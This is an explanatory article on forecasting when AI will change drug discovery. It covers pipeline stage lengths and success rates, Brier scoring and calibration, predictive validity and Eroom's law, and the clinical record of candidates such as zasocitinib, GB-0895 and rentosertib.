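# Forecasting when AI will change drug discovery: why predictions five to fifteen years ahead are imprecise

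## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

As of early December 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the country, had not given full approval to any AI-discovered drug. AI systems in general had become much stronger over the previous year.

Drug discovery is the search for a substance that could treat a disease, and drug development is the testing needed to turn that substance into a medicine doctors may prescribe. Researchers have used computers in this work since at least the molecular modelling of the 1980s. Most current interest is in machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An AI-discovered drug is one whose target or molecule researchers found or designed with machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows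 such drugs through human trials, notes that there is no agreed standard for using this label.

Expectations are high and vague. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), citing PitchBook data in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. Robert Nelsen, an investor at Arch Venture Partners, told them that AI "will fundamentally disrupt the industry" once better data and eventually quantum computing arrive. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, the trade editor Dogum hopes for better and faster drugs but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. It is hard to tell whether the two disagree, because the industry could change completely while most diseases stayed uncured. Neither statement is defined well enough for anyone to check it in 2036.

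### From target to approval

The pipeline is the sequence of steps from choosing a biological target to regulatory approval. A target is something in the body, often a protein, whose activity a drug could change. According to an introductory chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, work usually starts with a hypothesis that changing the activity of one target will alter the course of a disease. The hypothesis may be wrong, and if it is, the work based on it will fail. At this stage, researchers use computational methods to search genetic and cellular data for likely targets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a newer tool, the "virtual cell" model, meant to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change without a laboratory experiment. Researchers still need laboratory experiments to confirm the predictions of current versions.

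Next, chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target. Thousands of compounds may be candidates at the start, but only a small number look promising after early testing, according to *Step 1* of the FDA's drug development guide for patients. A molecule that binds to the target, called a ligand, is still far from being a drug. It must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, mostly avoid acting on other targets and be safe enough to take. Chemists therefore alter the molecule, test it and alter it again. Much of the field's AI work is at this stage because good data are plentiful and the modelling problems are tractable, as Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D*.

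Laboratory and animal tests then answer basic questions about safety, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. Researchers measure how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the compound, and which doses are harmful. Companies are already buying software that simulates a drug's toxicity or stability. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* adds that the US government's push to reduce animal testing will probably move more of this work to computers and human tissue models. Before starting trials in people, the developer sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing information and study plans. The agency then has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold.

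Trials in people normally come in three phases, which the FDA's *Step 3* sets out:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are.
- Phase 2 gives it to as many as several hundred patients with the disease. Researchers look at side effects and for signs that the drug works, but these trials are too small to show whether it will be beneficial.
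- Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and tests whether the drug offers a benefit to a specific population. Its size and length also make rare or delayed side effects easier to see.

Shaywitz expects AI to improve how trials select patients and sites, manage data and draft regulatory documents. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, was less optimistic. He told Primack and Rychlewski that the applications in development would handle statistics and medical writing, but not the expensive work of enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. Software also can't shorten some of the time a trial takes. As Shaywitz points out, researchers have to wait for a neurodegenerative disease to progress before they can learn whether a drug worked, and more computing doesn't make it progress faster.

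Finally, the company applies to sell the drug and submits everything from the animal studies to the Phase 3 results. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the review team has 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application. Specialists each review their own part, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official makes the decision. The agency can also ask for further studies, which can add years of delay for a drug that looked nearly finished.

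### Capability, use and patient outcomes

A "timeline" for AI in drug discovery may refer to capability (what a tool can do when tested), use (how widely laboratories rely on it), or patient outcomes (approvals, sales and cures).

The evidence for each currently looks very different. On capability, the standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein. Shaywitz calls it a magnificent achievement in a field unusually well suited to AI, since decades of experiments had supplied correct answers to learn from. On use, Stanford HAI counts AI-related work as 6.5% of life-science publications in 2025, up from under 1% in 2010. The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 biopharma leaders and insiders and found that AI was cutting the cost and time of work before human trials by as much as 70%, Axios reported in July 2026. That figure is the top of a range,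 and the respondents work in the industry. On patient outcomes, a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, co-authored by Shaywitz, calls the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited."

Progress in the laboratory can fail to benefit patients, partly because the quantity that is easy to increase is often the wrong one. Public databases list over a million ligands with known biological activity, but companies have brought only some thousands of drugs to market, as Shaywitz notes. A company that finds ligands ten times faster has made a real technical advance but may still produce no more drugs than before. A deeper reason is predictive validity, which is how closely a laboratory or computer test's ranking of candidates matches their later performance in patients. If a test ranks candidates badly, a faster model that reproduces the test perfectly will rank them just as badly.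 Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, says the industry is getting good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks, by which she means that the weak point is the choice of target.

Forecasts of patient outcomes also need to distinguish between approvals, sales and cures. An approval is a public decision with a date. Sales come later and depend on price, insurers and rival drugs. A cure is even harder to date, because doctors may need years of follow-up before they can say that a disease has not come back. Forecasts of the first approval and of "curing cancer" can therefore differ by decades without contradicting each other.

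Francis Collins, who led the US government's genome institute when scientists finished the first draft of the human genome in 2000, was right about what the technology would be able to do but wrong about what would reach patients. Around that time, he predicted that sequencing a person's complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. A 2021 review of his predictions in the trade magazine GEN noted that the sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014, sixteen years before his deadline.

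Collins also made predictions about medical care. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, forecast that by 2020 doctors would routinely use a patient's genes to predict the response to many drugs. In 2021 Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told GEN that such testing before prescription "remains relatively rare in the United States and elsewhere." Her hospital and a few others did it. She described obstacles such as clinicians not knowing how to act on the results and insurers not always paying for the tests, which had little to do with sequencing.

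Collins's forecasts ten years later show the gap more clearly. By 2010 the cost of sequencing had fallen about 14,000-fold in a decade, yet *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" so far. Collins now expected the $1,000 genome within three to five years, which was correct if Illumina's claim is accepted. He also thought that the limited medical value of genetic prediction was likely to change within five years, but eleven years later Relling still described its use as rare. His earlier forecast that doctors would match cancer treatment to the genetic "fingerprint" of each tumour by 2020 did better. The oncologist Jesse Salk told GEN that it was close to the mark, if not fully realised.

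### The terms of a forecast

Reviewers have disagreed about whether these predictions came true. GEN found them "fairly accurate overall" halfway to 2040. Collins judged that all six of his predictions for 2010 had come true, with caveats. *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, an essay on the site of the Center for Genetics and Society, a critical research group, held that the forecasts in one of his lectures had not. The reviewers were partly judging different lists, but vague wording also left room for disagreement. One of the 2010 predictions was that many primary-care providers would "begin to practise genetic medicine", and nobody had said how many providers, or what counted as practising it.

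A resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast came true, prevents that argument. A usable one names the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the matter. One example is "By 31 December 2031, will the FDA's public records show full approval of a drug whose molecule a machine-learning system generated, according to a scientific paper by its developers?" Someone could fairly object that this is too strict, since it leaves out drugs for which AI found only the target, but the objection should be made before the deadline. Agreeing on the definition early matters in practice because people dispute the label "AI-discovered" even for the drug closest to approval among those that carry it.

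A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. For someone answering that question in December 2026, the horizon is about five years.

Forecasters often give a single date instead of a yes-or-no answer, which leaves out a lot of information. A forecaster's median is the date that they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. In surveys, "median" also means the middle answer when the group's answers are put in order. A group whose median is 2031 may include people who say 2028 and people who say 2050.

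An interval forecast shows more of the uncertainty by giving a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, an 80% interval of 2028 to 2038 for the first approval leaves a 20% chance that approval comes earlier, later or never. Anyone can make an interval likely to contain the outcome by making it very wide, so a good forecaster aims for narrow ranges that still contain the outcome as often as stated.

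A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The FDA puts the share of drugs that move on from Phase 2 at about 33%, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about a drug entering Phase 2 might start by giving it about a one in three chance of moving on. Choosing the comparable cases is the difficult part. To judge the broader claim that AI will transform drug discovery, a forecaster could compare AI with earlier advances such as genetically engineered proteins, genomics and high-speed laboratory screening. Shaywitz observes that the industry absorbed these without an obvious improvement in overall productivity. That base rate is discouraging, but it rests on a handful of cases, and AI may differ from them in ways that matter.

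Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single event that was given a 70% chance and didn't happen is very weak evidence of poor calibration, because about three in ten such events won't happen even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

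### The Brier score

To grade forecasts of yes-or-no events, researchers commonly use the Brier score, which for one event is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Take two forecasters who answer the same question about an approval, one with 90% and the other with 60%:

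| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The forecaster who says 90% scores 0.15 better than the one who says 60% if the approval comes, and 0.45 worse if it does not. Because the possible loss is three times the gain, saying 90% gives the better average score only if events of this kind happen more than 75% of the time. If they happen 60% of the time, always answering 90% averages 0.33 and always answering 60% averages 0.24, where lower is better. If they happen 90% of the time, the averages are 0.09 and 0.18. In each case the forecaster whose number matches the true frequency scores best, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

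Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark, with lower scores being better. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.) The score also rewards separating likely successes from likely failures, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose a forecaster gives every drug entering Phase 2 the base rate of 33%. If a third of them do advance, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and averages about 0.22, but has told an investor nothing about which drug to back. A second forecaster who correctly sorts the same drugs into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance and one with a 56% chance, is just as well calibrated and averages about 0.17.

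A forecaster can get a good average score by picking easy questions, such as whether the FDA will approve any new cancer drug next year. Comparisons are therefore fair only when people answer the same questions at about the same time. A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, so someone who gives a probability today for an event in 2041 will wait up to fifteen years for a single score.

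## A model of the pipeline: what fits into five, ten and fifteen years

We can't check a forecast for 2041 yet, but the drug pipeline already limits what can happen by then. Every medicine has to pass through the stages in order, and each stage takes time and eliminates candidates. A simple model of these delays and losses gives a rough idea of which drugs could be approved by a given date and how many will be.

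### Success rates and stage lengths

The most recent large set of success rates comes from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline. It covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. In Phase 1, 47.3% of them passed, in Phase 2 28.0% and in Phase 3 55.0%, and regulators approved 91.8% of the applications that followed. The chance that a drug entering Phase 1 reaches approval is the product of the four:

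0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

Of every 100 candidates, about 47 reach Phase 2, 13 reach Phase 3, 7 reach an application for approval, and between 6 and 7 are approved.

A "programme" here means one drug for one disease. A cancer drug tested against four kinds of tumour counts four times, so a drug's chance of being approved for at least one disease is higher than 6.7%. Success rates also vary widely between diseases. Chancellor puts them at 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. A company that moved from cancer to blood disorders could expect about four times the success rate without improving its methods, so a fair comparison of AI-discovered drugs with the industry average has to account for which diseases the drugs treat.

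The average has also been falling. Earlier editions of the same analysis put it at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. This is partly because companies now often enrol patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit, so they drop weak drugs sooner. Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Success rates in the later phases also fell, so they did not offset the drop in Phase 1.

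Small errors in these rates compound. A hundred candidates yield 8.9 approvals if the true rate in each of the three trial phases is a tenth higher than the model assumes, and 4.9 if each is a tenth lower. *The Health of Nations Fund*, which simulates a large portfolio of drug projects, scaled its success rates up and down by a tenth, and the average annual return on equity ranged from 10.3% to 13.1%.

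Stage lengths are harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, and the median clinical part at 8.3 years. That leaves roughly four to seven years for discovery and laboratory work, and the model uses five. In an outlook for 2026 in the trade magazine Drug Target Review, AI consultant Raminderpal Singh says it traditionally takes three to four years to find a molecule worth taking into preclinical testing, which is consistent with that range once the animal studies are added.

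IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports a newer and longer figure for the clinical part, a median of 10 years in 2025. IQVIA runs clinical trials and sells health data, so it sees a large share of the industry. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) lists IQVIA's earlier figures as 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024. A forecaster who built this model with the 2024 figure would have expected the same drugs to be approved about a year earlier than one who used the 2025 figure.

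Trials take up only part of those ten years. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* put the gaps between trials at 17 months per programme in 2024, and its successor, *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), found that they grew by three months in 2025. The FDA's review takes about ten months. If the ten years run from the first human dose to approval, subtracting the gaps and the review leaves about 7.5 years for the trials.

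| Stage | Years | Share of candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory work | 5 | not counted |
| Phases 1 to 3 | 7.5 | 7.3% |
| Gaps between trials | 1.7 | – |
| Regulatory review | 0.8 | 91.8% |
| Total | 15 | 6.7% from Phase 1 |

The median times for separate stages do not add up exactly to the median for the whole process, and half of the programmes that finish take longer than the median. Fifteen years is a rough guide for a typical project, and a few will finish much sooner.

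### Three changes, one at a time

Suppose that AI halves the discovery stage, or raises Phase 2 success by half, or halves the length of trials. The model gives these results:

| Change | Years from start of project | Years from entering Phase 1 | Approvals per 100 entering Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Halve discovery | 12.5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Raise Phase 2 success from 28% to 42% | 15 | 10 | 10.0 |
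| Halve the trials | 11.25 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| All three | 8.75 | 6.25 | 10.0 |

Halving discovery time is the change closest to current practice. Singh expects AI to cut the search for a preclinical candidate to between 13 and 18 months. OpenAI notes that Insilico Medicine has reported taking a drug for a lung disease into Phase 1 in under 30 months, the length of the halved stage in the table. Halving this stage saves only a sixth of the total time and doesn't raise the number of approvals per hundred candidates. It could still raise the number of approvals per year if companies used the savings to put more candidates into trials. But Chancellor told Pharmaceutical Executive, in *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), that the top 25 companies increased research spending by 45% over five years while the number of drugs entering their pipelines fell by 32%.

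Raising Phase 2 success adds 3.3 approvals per hundred candidates, a 50% increase, but doesn't shorten development. The figure assumes that Phase 3 success stays at 55%, so the extra drugs that pass Phase 2 must be as good as the ones that pass now. If companies only relaxed their Phase 2 criteria, the weaker drugs would fail in Phase 3 instead, at greater expense. Even a real improvement would increase spending on Phase 3, because about 20 candidates per hundred would need a trial, up from 13 today.

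Halving the length of the trials saves the most time, 3.75 years. The gaps between trials would stay the same, because they depend on how fast companies make decisions, raise money and prepare the next study. Halving the gaps too would save another ten months. Cutting the time in half is also an ambitious assumption. OpenAI cites one estimate that AI tools would cut the clinical stage by "more than 20 percent", or a little over two of the ten years.

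### The chance of at least one approval

Forecasts about AI-discovered drugs often concern the first approval, which depends on a whole group of candidates. Let p_i be the chance that candidate number i wins approval, so that its chance of failing is 1 − p_i. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that one drug's result gives no information about another's, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. The chance of at least one approval is whatever remains:

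1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the candidates are multiplied together.

Take ten hypothetical candidates, two in Phase 3, three in Phase 2 and five in Phase 1. Citeline's rates give each Phase 3 candidate a 50.5% chance of approval, each Phase 2 candidate 14.1% and each Phase 1 candidate 6.7%:

1 − (0.495² × 0.859³ × 0.933⁵) ≈ 0.89

With ten candidates all in Phase 1, the answer would be 50%.

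Those are the chances of approval at any time. In a forecast with a deadline, p_i has to be the chance of approval by that date. If both Phase 3 candidates, half of the successful Phase 2 candidates and none of the Phase 1 candidates finish within five years, the chance of at least one approval falls from 89% to 80%. Without the two Phase 3 candidates, it is 20%. The other eight candidates contribute very little to the five-year forecast, so a long list of drugs in early trials is weak evidence about approvals within five years.

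Independence is the doubtful assumption. Several companies may be testing different molecules against the same target, and if the target has little to do with the disease, all of the molecules will fail. An extreme case makes the effect easy to see. Let ten Phase 1 candidates share one target that has a one in three chance of being right. If it is right, each drug has a 20% chance of approval, and if it is wrong, none has any. Each candidate still has a 6.7% chance overall, as before, but the results for the group look very different:

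| Approvals among ten candidates | Independent outcomes | One shared target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| One or two | 47% | 19% |
| Three or more | 3% | 11% |

The average number of approvals is about 0.67 in both columns, but sharing a target makes complete failure and several successes more likely.

A shared method can have the same effect, though less dramatically. If several companies train their models on the same public data, and those data don't cover a kind of toxicity, many of their molecules may have the same hidden fault. Uncertainty about the success rate matters even more. If a thousand independent candidates were each known to have a 6.7% chance, a forecaster would expect 67 approvals, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical miss) of about 8. If the rate for the whole class were equally likely to be 3.4% or 10%, the standard deviation would be about 34,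 and adding more candidates would hardly reduce it relative to the expected number of approvals. The rate for AI-discovered drugs is uncertain in this way because the early trial results are few and come mostly from Phase 1.

### What decides each horizon

At the median pace, a drug that enters Phase 1 in December 2026 reaches approval in December 2036. Halving the length of the trials brings that forward to early 2033, which is still too late for a five-year forecast. Nearly all the new drugs that reach patients by the end of 2031 will therefore come from candidates already in human trials, especially late-stage ones. Even a major advance in drug-design tools in 2027 would have almost no effect on approvals by then, although software that speeds up trials already under way could have some.

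For the industry as a whole, this makes five-year forecasts fairly precise. Based on the late-stage pipeline and past success rates, the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new drugs to reach the market worldwide each year for the next five years. The last five years brought 388, or about 78 a year, so the forecast is close to a continuation. Forecasts like this are more precise when they cover many candidates. If 750 independent candidates each had an even chance, the expected number of successes would be 375, with a standard deviation of about 14, or 4%. With two candidates, the expected number would be one, with a standard deviation of 0.7, or 70%. There are few late-stage AI-discovered drugs, so the result of a single trial can change a forecast about them considerably, even over five years.

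At ten years, the important molecules are those now in early trials and those that researchers will design with roughly today's tools. At the present median pace, a drug must enter Phase 1 by about now to reach approval by the end of 2036. If trials took half as long, it could enter as late as the autumn of 2030. One of today's tools is *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), a system in which AI agents choose and run the computational steps of early discovery and revise the plan as results come in. According to the paper that introduces it, better methods "do not automatically translate into more efficient drug development." A ten-year forecaster can check how quickly such tools produce candidates, but can't yet know whether those candidates will do better in Phase 2 than earlier ones. Most of the evidence on that will arrive in the late 2020s.

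The fifteen-year forecast runs to December 2041. If the pipeline keeps its present speed, a project has to begin now to finish by that date. If all three improvements arrive, a project could begin in early 2033, with whatever tools researchers have then, and still finish in time. So the more someone expects AI to speed up the pipeline, the more their forecast for 2041 depends on tools that nobody has built or tested.

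Trial rules may change within the same period. In March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on replacing animal tests, and the next month it announced that it had met its first-year goals for reducing them. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for AI-designed drugs, cites both. According to OpenAI, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development in December 2025, one that helps assess liver disease in trials. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer, as Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. These steps are modest so far, and none removes the need for large trials in patients.

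The pandemic is the best recent evidence on how fast the rules could change. Companies and regulators used flexible regulation and protocols agreed beforehand to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments at extraordinary speed. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a retrospective on the consultancy's yearly study of drug research, observes that the willingness to work this way faded as the emergency ended. The median clinical development time reached ten years in 2022 and again in 2025. The pandemic showed that development can be much faster than the median, but this was not enough to sustain the faster pace.

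### Why better tests can matter more than faster screening

The model treats the Phase 2 success rate as an input that can be raised directly. In practice, researchers have to send better drugs into trials to raise it, and that depends on the predictive validity of the tests they use to choose those drugs. Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a mathematical model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to find out how much predictive validity matters.

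Each candidate in their model has two scores. The first, Y, is its result in a laboratory, animal or computer test. The second, R, is how well it would really perform, with approval as the final standard. Both scores follow a bell curve across the candidates, and the correlation between them, ρ, stands for predictive validity. At ρ = 1 the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it is useless. Researchers keep only the candidates whose test score is above a threshold y_t, and a candidate is truly good if its R is above another threshold, r_t. The share of chosen candidates that are truly good is

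P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t)

Screening more compounds lets researchers be choosier, so the model represents higher throughput as a higher threshold, y_t. A team that screens a thousand compounds for each one it keeps can set y_t higher than a team that screens a hundred.

Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is truly good. The formula then gives approximately these shares of good drugs among the ones chosen:

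| Correlation of test with results in patients | Keep the best 1 in 1,000 | Keep the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

Starting from a correlation of 0.4 and one in a thousand, screening ten times as many compounds raises the share from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation by 0.1 instead raises the share to 23%. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they examined, and in some conditions a gain of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold difference in throughput. They suspect most people in drug discovery would regard 0.1 as a small difference, lost in experimental noise, if they could measure it at all.

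The top row of the table matters most for AI. Screening ten times as many compounds helps considerably when the test is good, but achieves almost nothing when the test is nearly uninformative. Fast computational design is therefore much more useful for diseases with good tests, and the same software could look revolutionary for one disease and useless for another.

Adding more tests does not always make up for a poor one. Scannell and Bosley calculated that if a tenth of the starting candidates are good, one step with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Three steps with correlations of 0.6 need 70, and a larger share of the candidates they select are bad. A second test can make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with results in patients. An AI model that learns to reproduce an existing laboratory test could be such a test.

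*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20% showed evidence of moving on to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drug therapies whose later fate the reviewers could classify, three led to a new drug approved for the condition tested in animals, and another 29 had approval for a different condition. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, which covers a wider range of diseases, found that only 5% of animal-tested therapies go on to regulatory approval. These figures don't directly measure the correlation between animal and human results, because therapies also stall for lack of money or interest, but they are consistent with current tests ranking candidates poorly.

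The model depends on a correlation that hardly anyone knows for a real test, because measuring it would mean giving patients many drugs that had failed the test. It also assumes bell curves for convenience, although other shapes often gave similar results. These weaknesses make the exact percentages unreliable, but they matter less for the general point that a small gain in accuracy can equal a very large gain in speed.

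### Eroom's law

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain a long decline in the productivity of drug research, which Scannell and other colleagues had named Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a total fall of roughly a hundredfold.

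Meanwhile, the tools of drug discovery improved greatly. By the end of the 1990s, chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as at the start of the 1980s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and the cost of screening compounds against proteins fell tenfold. If these tools determined output, approvals per dollar should have risen sharply.

Scannell argues in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that drug research has little further use for its best tests. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers found good drugs with them. Those drugs later lost their patents and became cheap generics, leaving companies little reason to keep working on the same diseases. Generics now fill over 90% of US prescriptions. Companies moved to conditions such as advanced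 Alzheimer's disease, where the tests are poor. If tests predict human results less well on average, that could cancel out enormous gains in speed.

Others give more weight to the idea that researchers made the easiest discoveries first, which Chancellor calls perhaps inevitable. Scannell and Bosley object that this can be circular, because people often judge how easy a discovery was by how productive research was at the time. They suggest more specifically that researchers ran out of models with high predictive validity. This fits the history but remains a hypothesis, because nobody measured predictive validity over those sixty years.

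The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell describes a rise since then that is small compared with the earlier fall. Yearly FDA approvals have roughly doubled from the old range of 20 to 30. Charles River, which runs laboratory studies for drug developers, lists 20 in 2005 and 46 in 2025. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so the number of eligible patients per drug has fallen. Scannell thinks this fits the theory, because a disease with a simple genetic cause is easier to reproduce in a laboratory test.

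Other measures of productivity are less encouraging. Deloitte's estimate of what the largest companies spend to bring a drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Their expected return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022 and recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) combines success rates, trial length and trial complexity into one index. The index rose from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024, but it had stayed above 15 until 2019. IQVIA has published conflicting accounts of what came next. Its head of clinical development wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that productivity improved in 2025, whereas the IQVIA Institute wrote in its summary that the improvement "was not sustained."

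Eroom's law shows the risk of extrapolating a trend, whether it is falling or rising. In 2010 a forecaster had a record of sixty years of steady decline in new drugs approved per dollar of R&D, far longer than any record for AI in drug discovery. Extending that trend would have predicted a further threefold fall by 2025. That didn't happen, and the causes of the change (genetics, a move to rare diseases, and perhaps better choices about which drugs to stop developing) became clear only later.

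### Assumptions that fast AI progress could break

The model assumes that the future pipeline works like the present one, with different numbers. The assumption most worth questioning is that success rates can change only a little. A computer model that predicted human responses well would raise predictive validity, and approvals could then rise by far more than the 50% increase in the table above. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate alone would give 13.4 approvals per hundred candidates.

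Scannell doubts that this will come soon and expects AI's effect on the industry's overall productivity to be modest in the near term. AI learns from data, and for poorly treated diseases the existing data come largely from the same tests that failed to predict results in patients. He relied on technical assessments from 2021, and AI systems have become much more capable since. A better system can extract more from a given dataset, choose more informative experiments and combine kinds of evidence that people study separately, but it cannot recover information that no experiment recorded. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the necessary information about human disease is in existing data, and how quickly laboratories can collect the rest. If most of it is there, success rates could rise within a few years of a good enough model, but otherwise laboratories would have to run the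 missing experiments first.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts uneven progress for a similar reason. Fields in which a computer can check an answer may advance much faster than fields that need physical experiments, and a new molecule from an AI agent can still need a decade of clinical testing. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming is therefore poor evidence that trials will get faster, although it is good evidence that molecular design will.

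AI could also change the number of candidates, which the model fixes at 100. If cheaper discovery doubled the number entering trials, approvals would double at the same success rate. But companies would need money and patients for twice as many trials. Enrolment is already slow, and took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The extra candidates might also be worse on average than the ones companies would have chosen first, and then approvals would less than double.

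Companies could also overlap the stages by preparing a Phase 3 trial while Phase 2 is still running, and AI might make this less risky by predicting the Phase 2 result. Removing every gap between trials would save about 20 months without any change in biology or regulation. Companies would still have to wait for the disease to progress during trials, unless regulators accepted evidence from shorter ones.

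## The clinical record of AI-discovered drugs

The pipeline model includes a success rate for AI-discovered drugs, which so far can be estimated from only a few dozen completed trials. The best-known late-stage candidates are zasocitinib for psoriasis, GB-0895 for asthma and rentosertib for a lung disease. Only zasocitinib has Phase 3 results, and its discoverer objects to calling it AI-discovered.

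### Three late-stage candidates

Zasocitinib is a once-daily pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 and took it through Phase 2 trials. In December 2022 the Japanese company Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront for it. Nimbus had announced good Phase 2b results the month before but had not yet released the figures, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect*.

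Takeda then ran two Phase 3 trials in plaque psoriasis, comparing the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. One of them (NCT06108544) enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on placebo. More than 90% of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to AJMC (2026). Takeda also compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a rival pill that also blocks TYK2, in another trial. Skin cleared completely in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA is giving Takeda's application a faster "priority" review. A decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

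GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma that would be injected every six months. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it was "optimized using AI" to bind tightly to the protein TSLP and to last longer in the body. The company is running two Phase 3 trials, SOLAIRIA-1 and SOLAIRIA-2, each planned for 786 people. SOLAIRIA-1 (NCT07276724) began on 3 December 2025, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' survey *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Generate expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028, and the trial registry lists late 2028 to early 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. That schedule has little slack, so slow enrolment would probably delay the results.

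Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), has the strongest claim of any candidate to being an AI-discovered drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says it used generative AI to find both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

The Phase 2a trial lasted 12 weeks and involved 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the rise was 10.9 to 185.9 mL, so the true average could be close to zero or nearly twice the reported figure. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years.

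In Insilico's Phase 3 trial (NCT07687459), about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will receive either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the estimated date for the main results in the registry is October 2029. AIAIAI.FYI reports that a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. Three years looks too early, since it would put approval in September 2029, a month before the main results are due.

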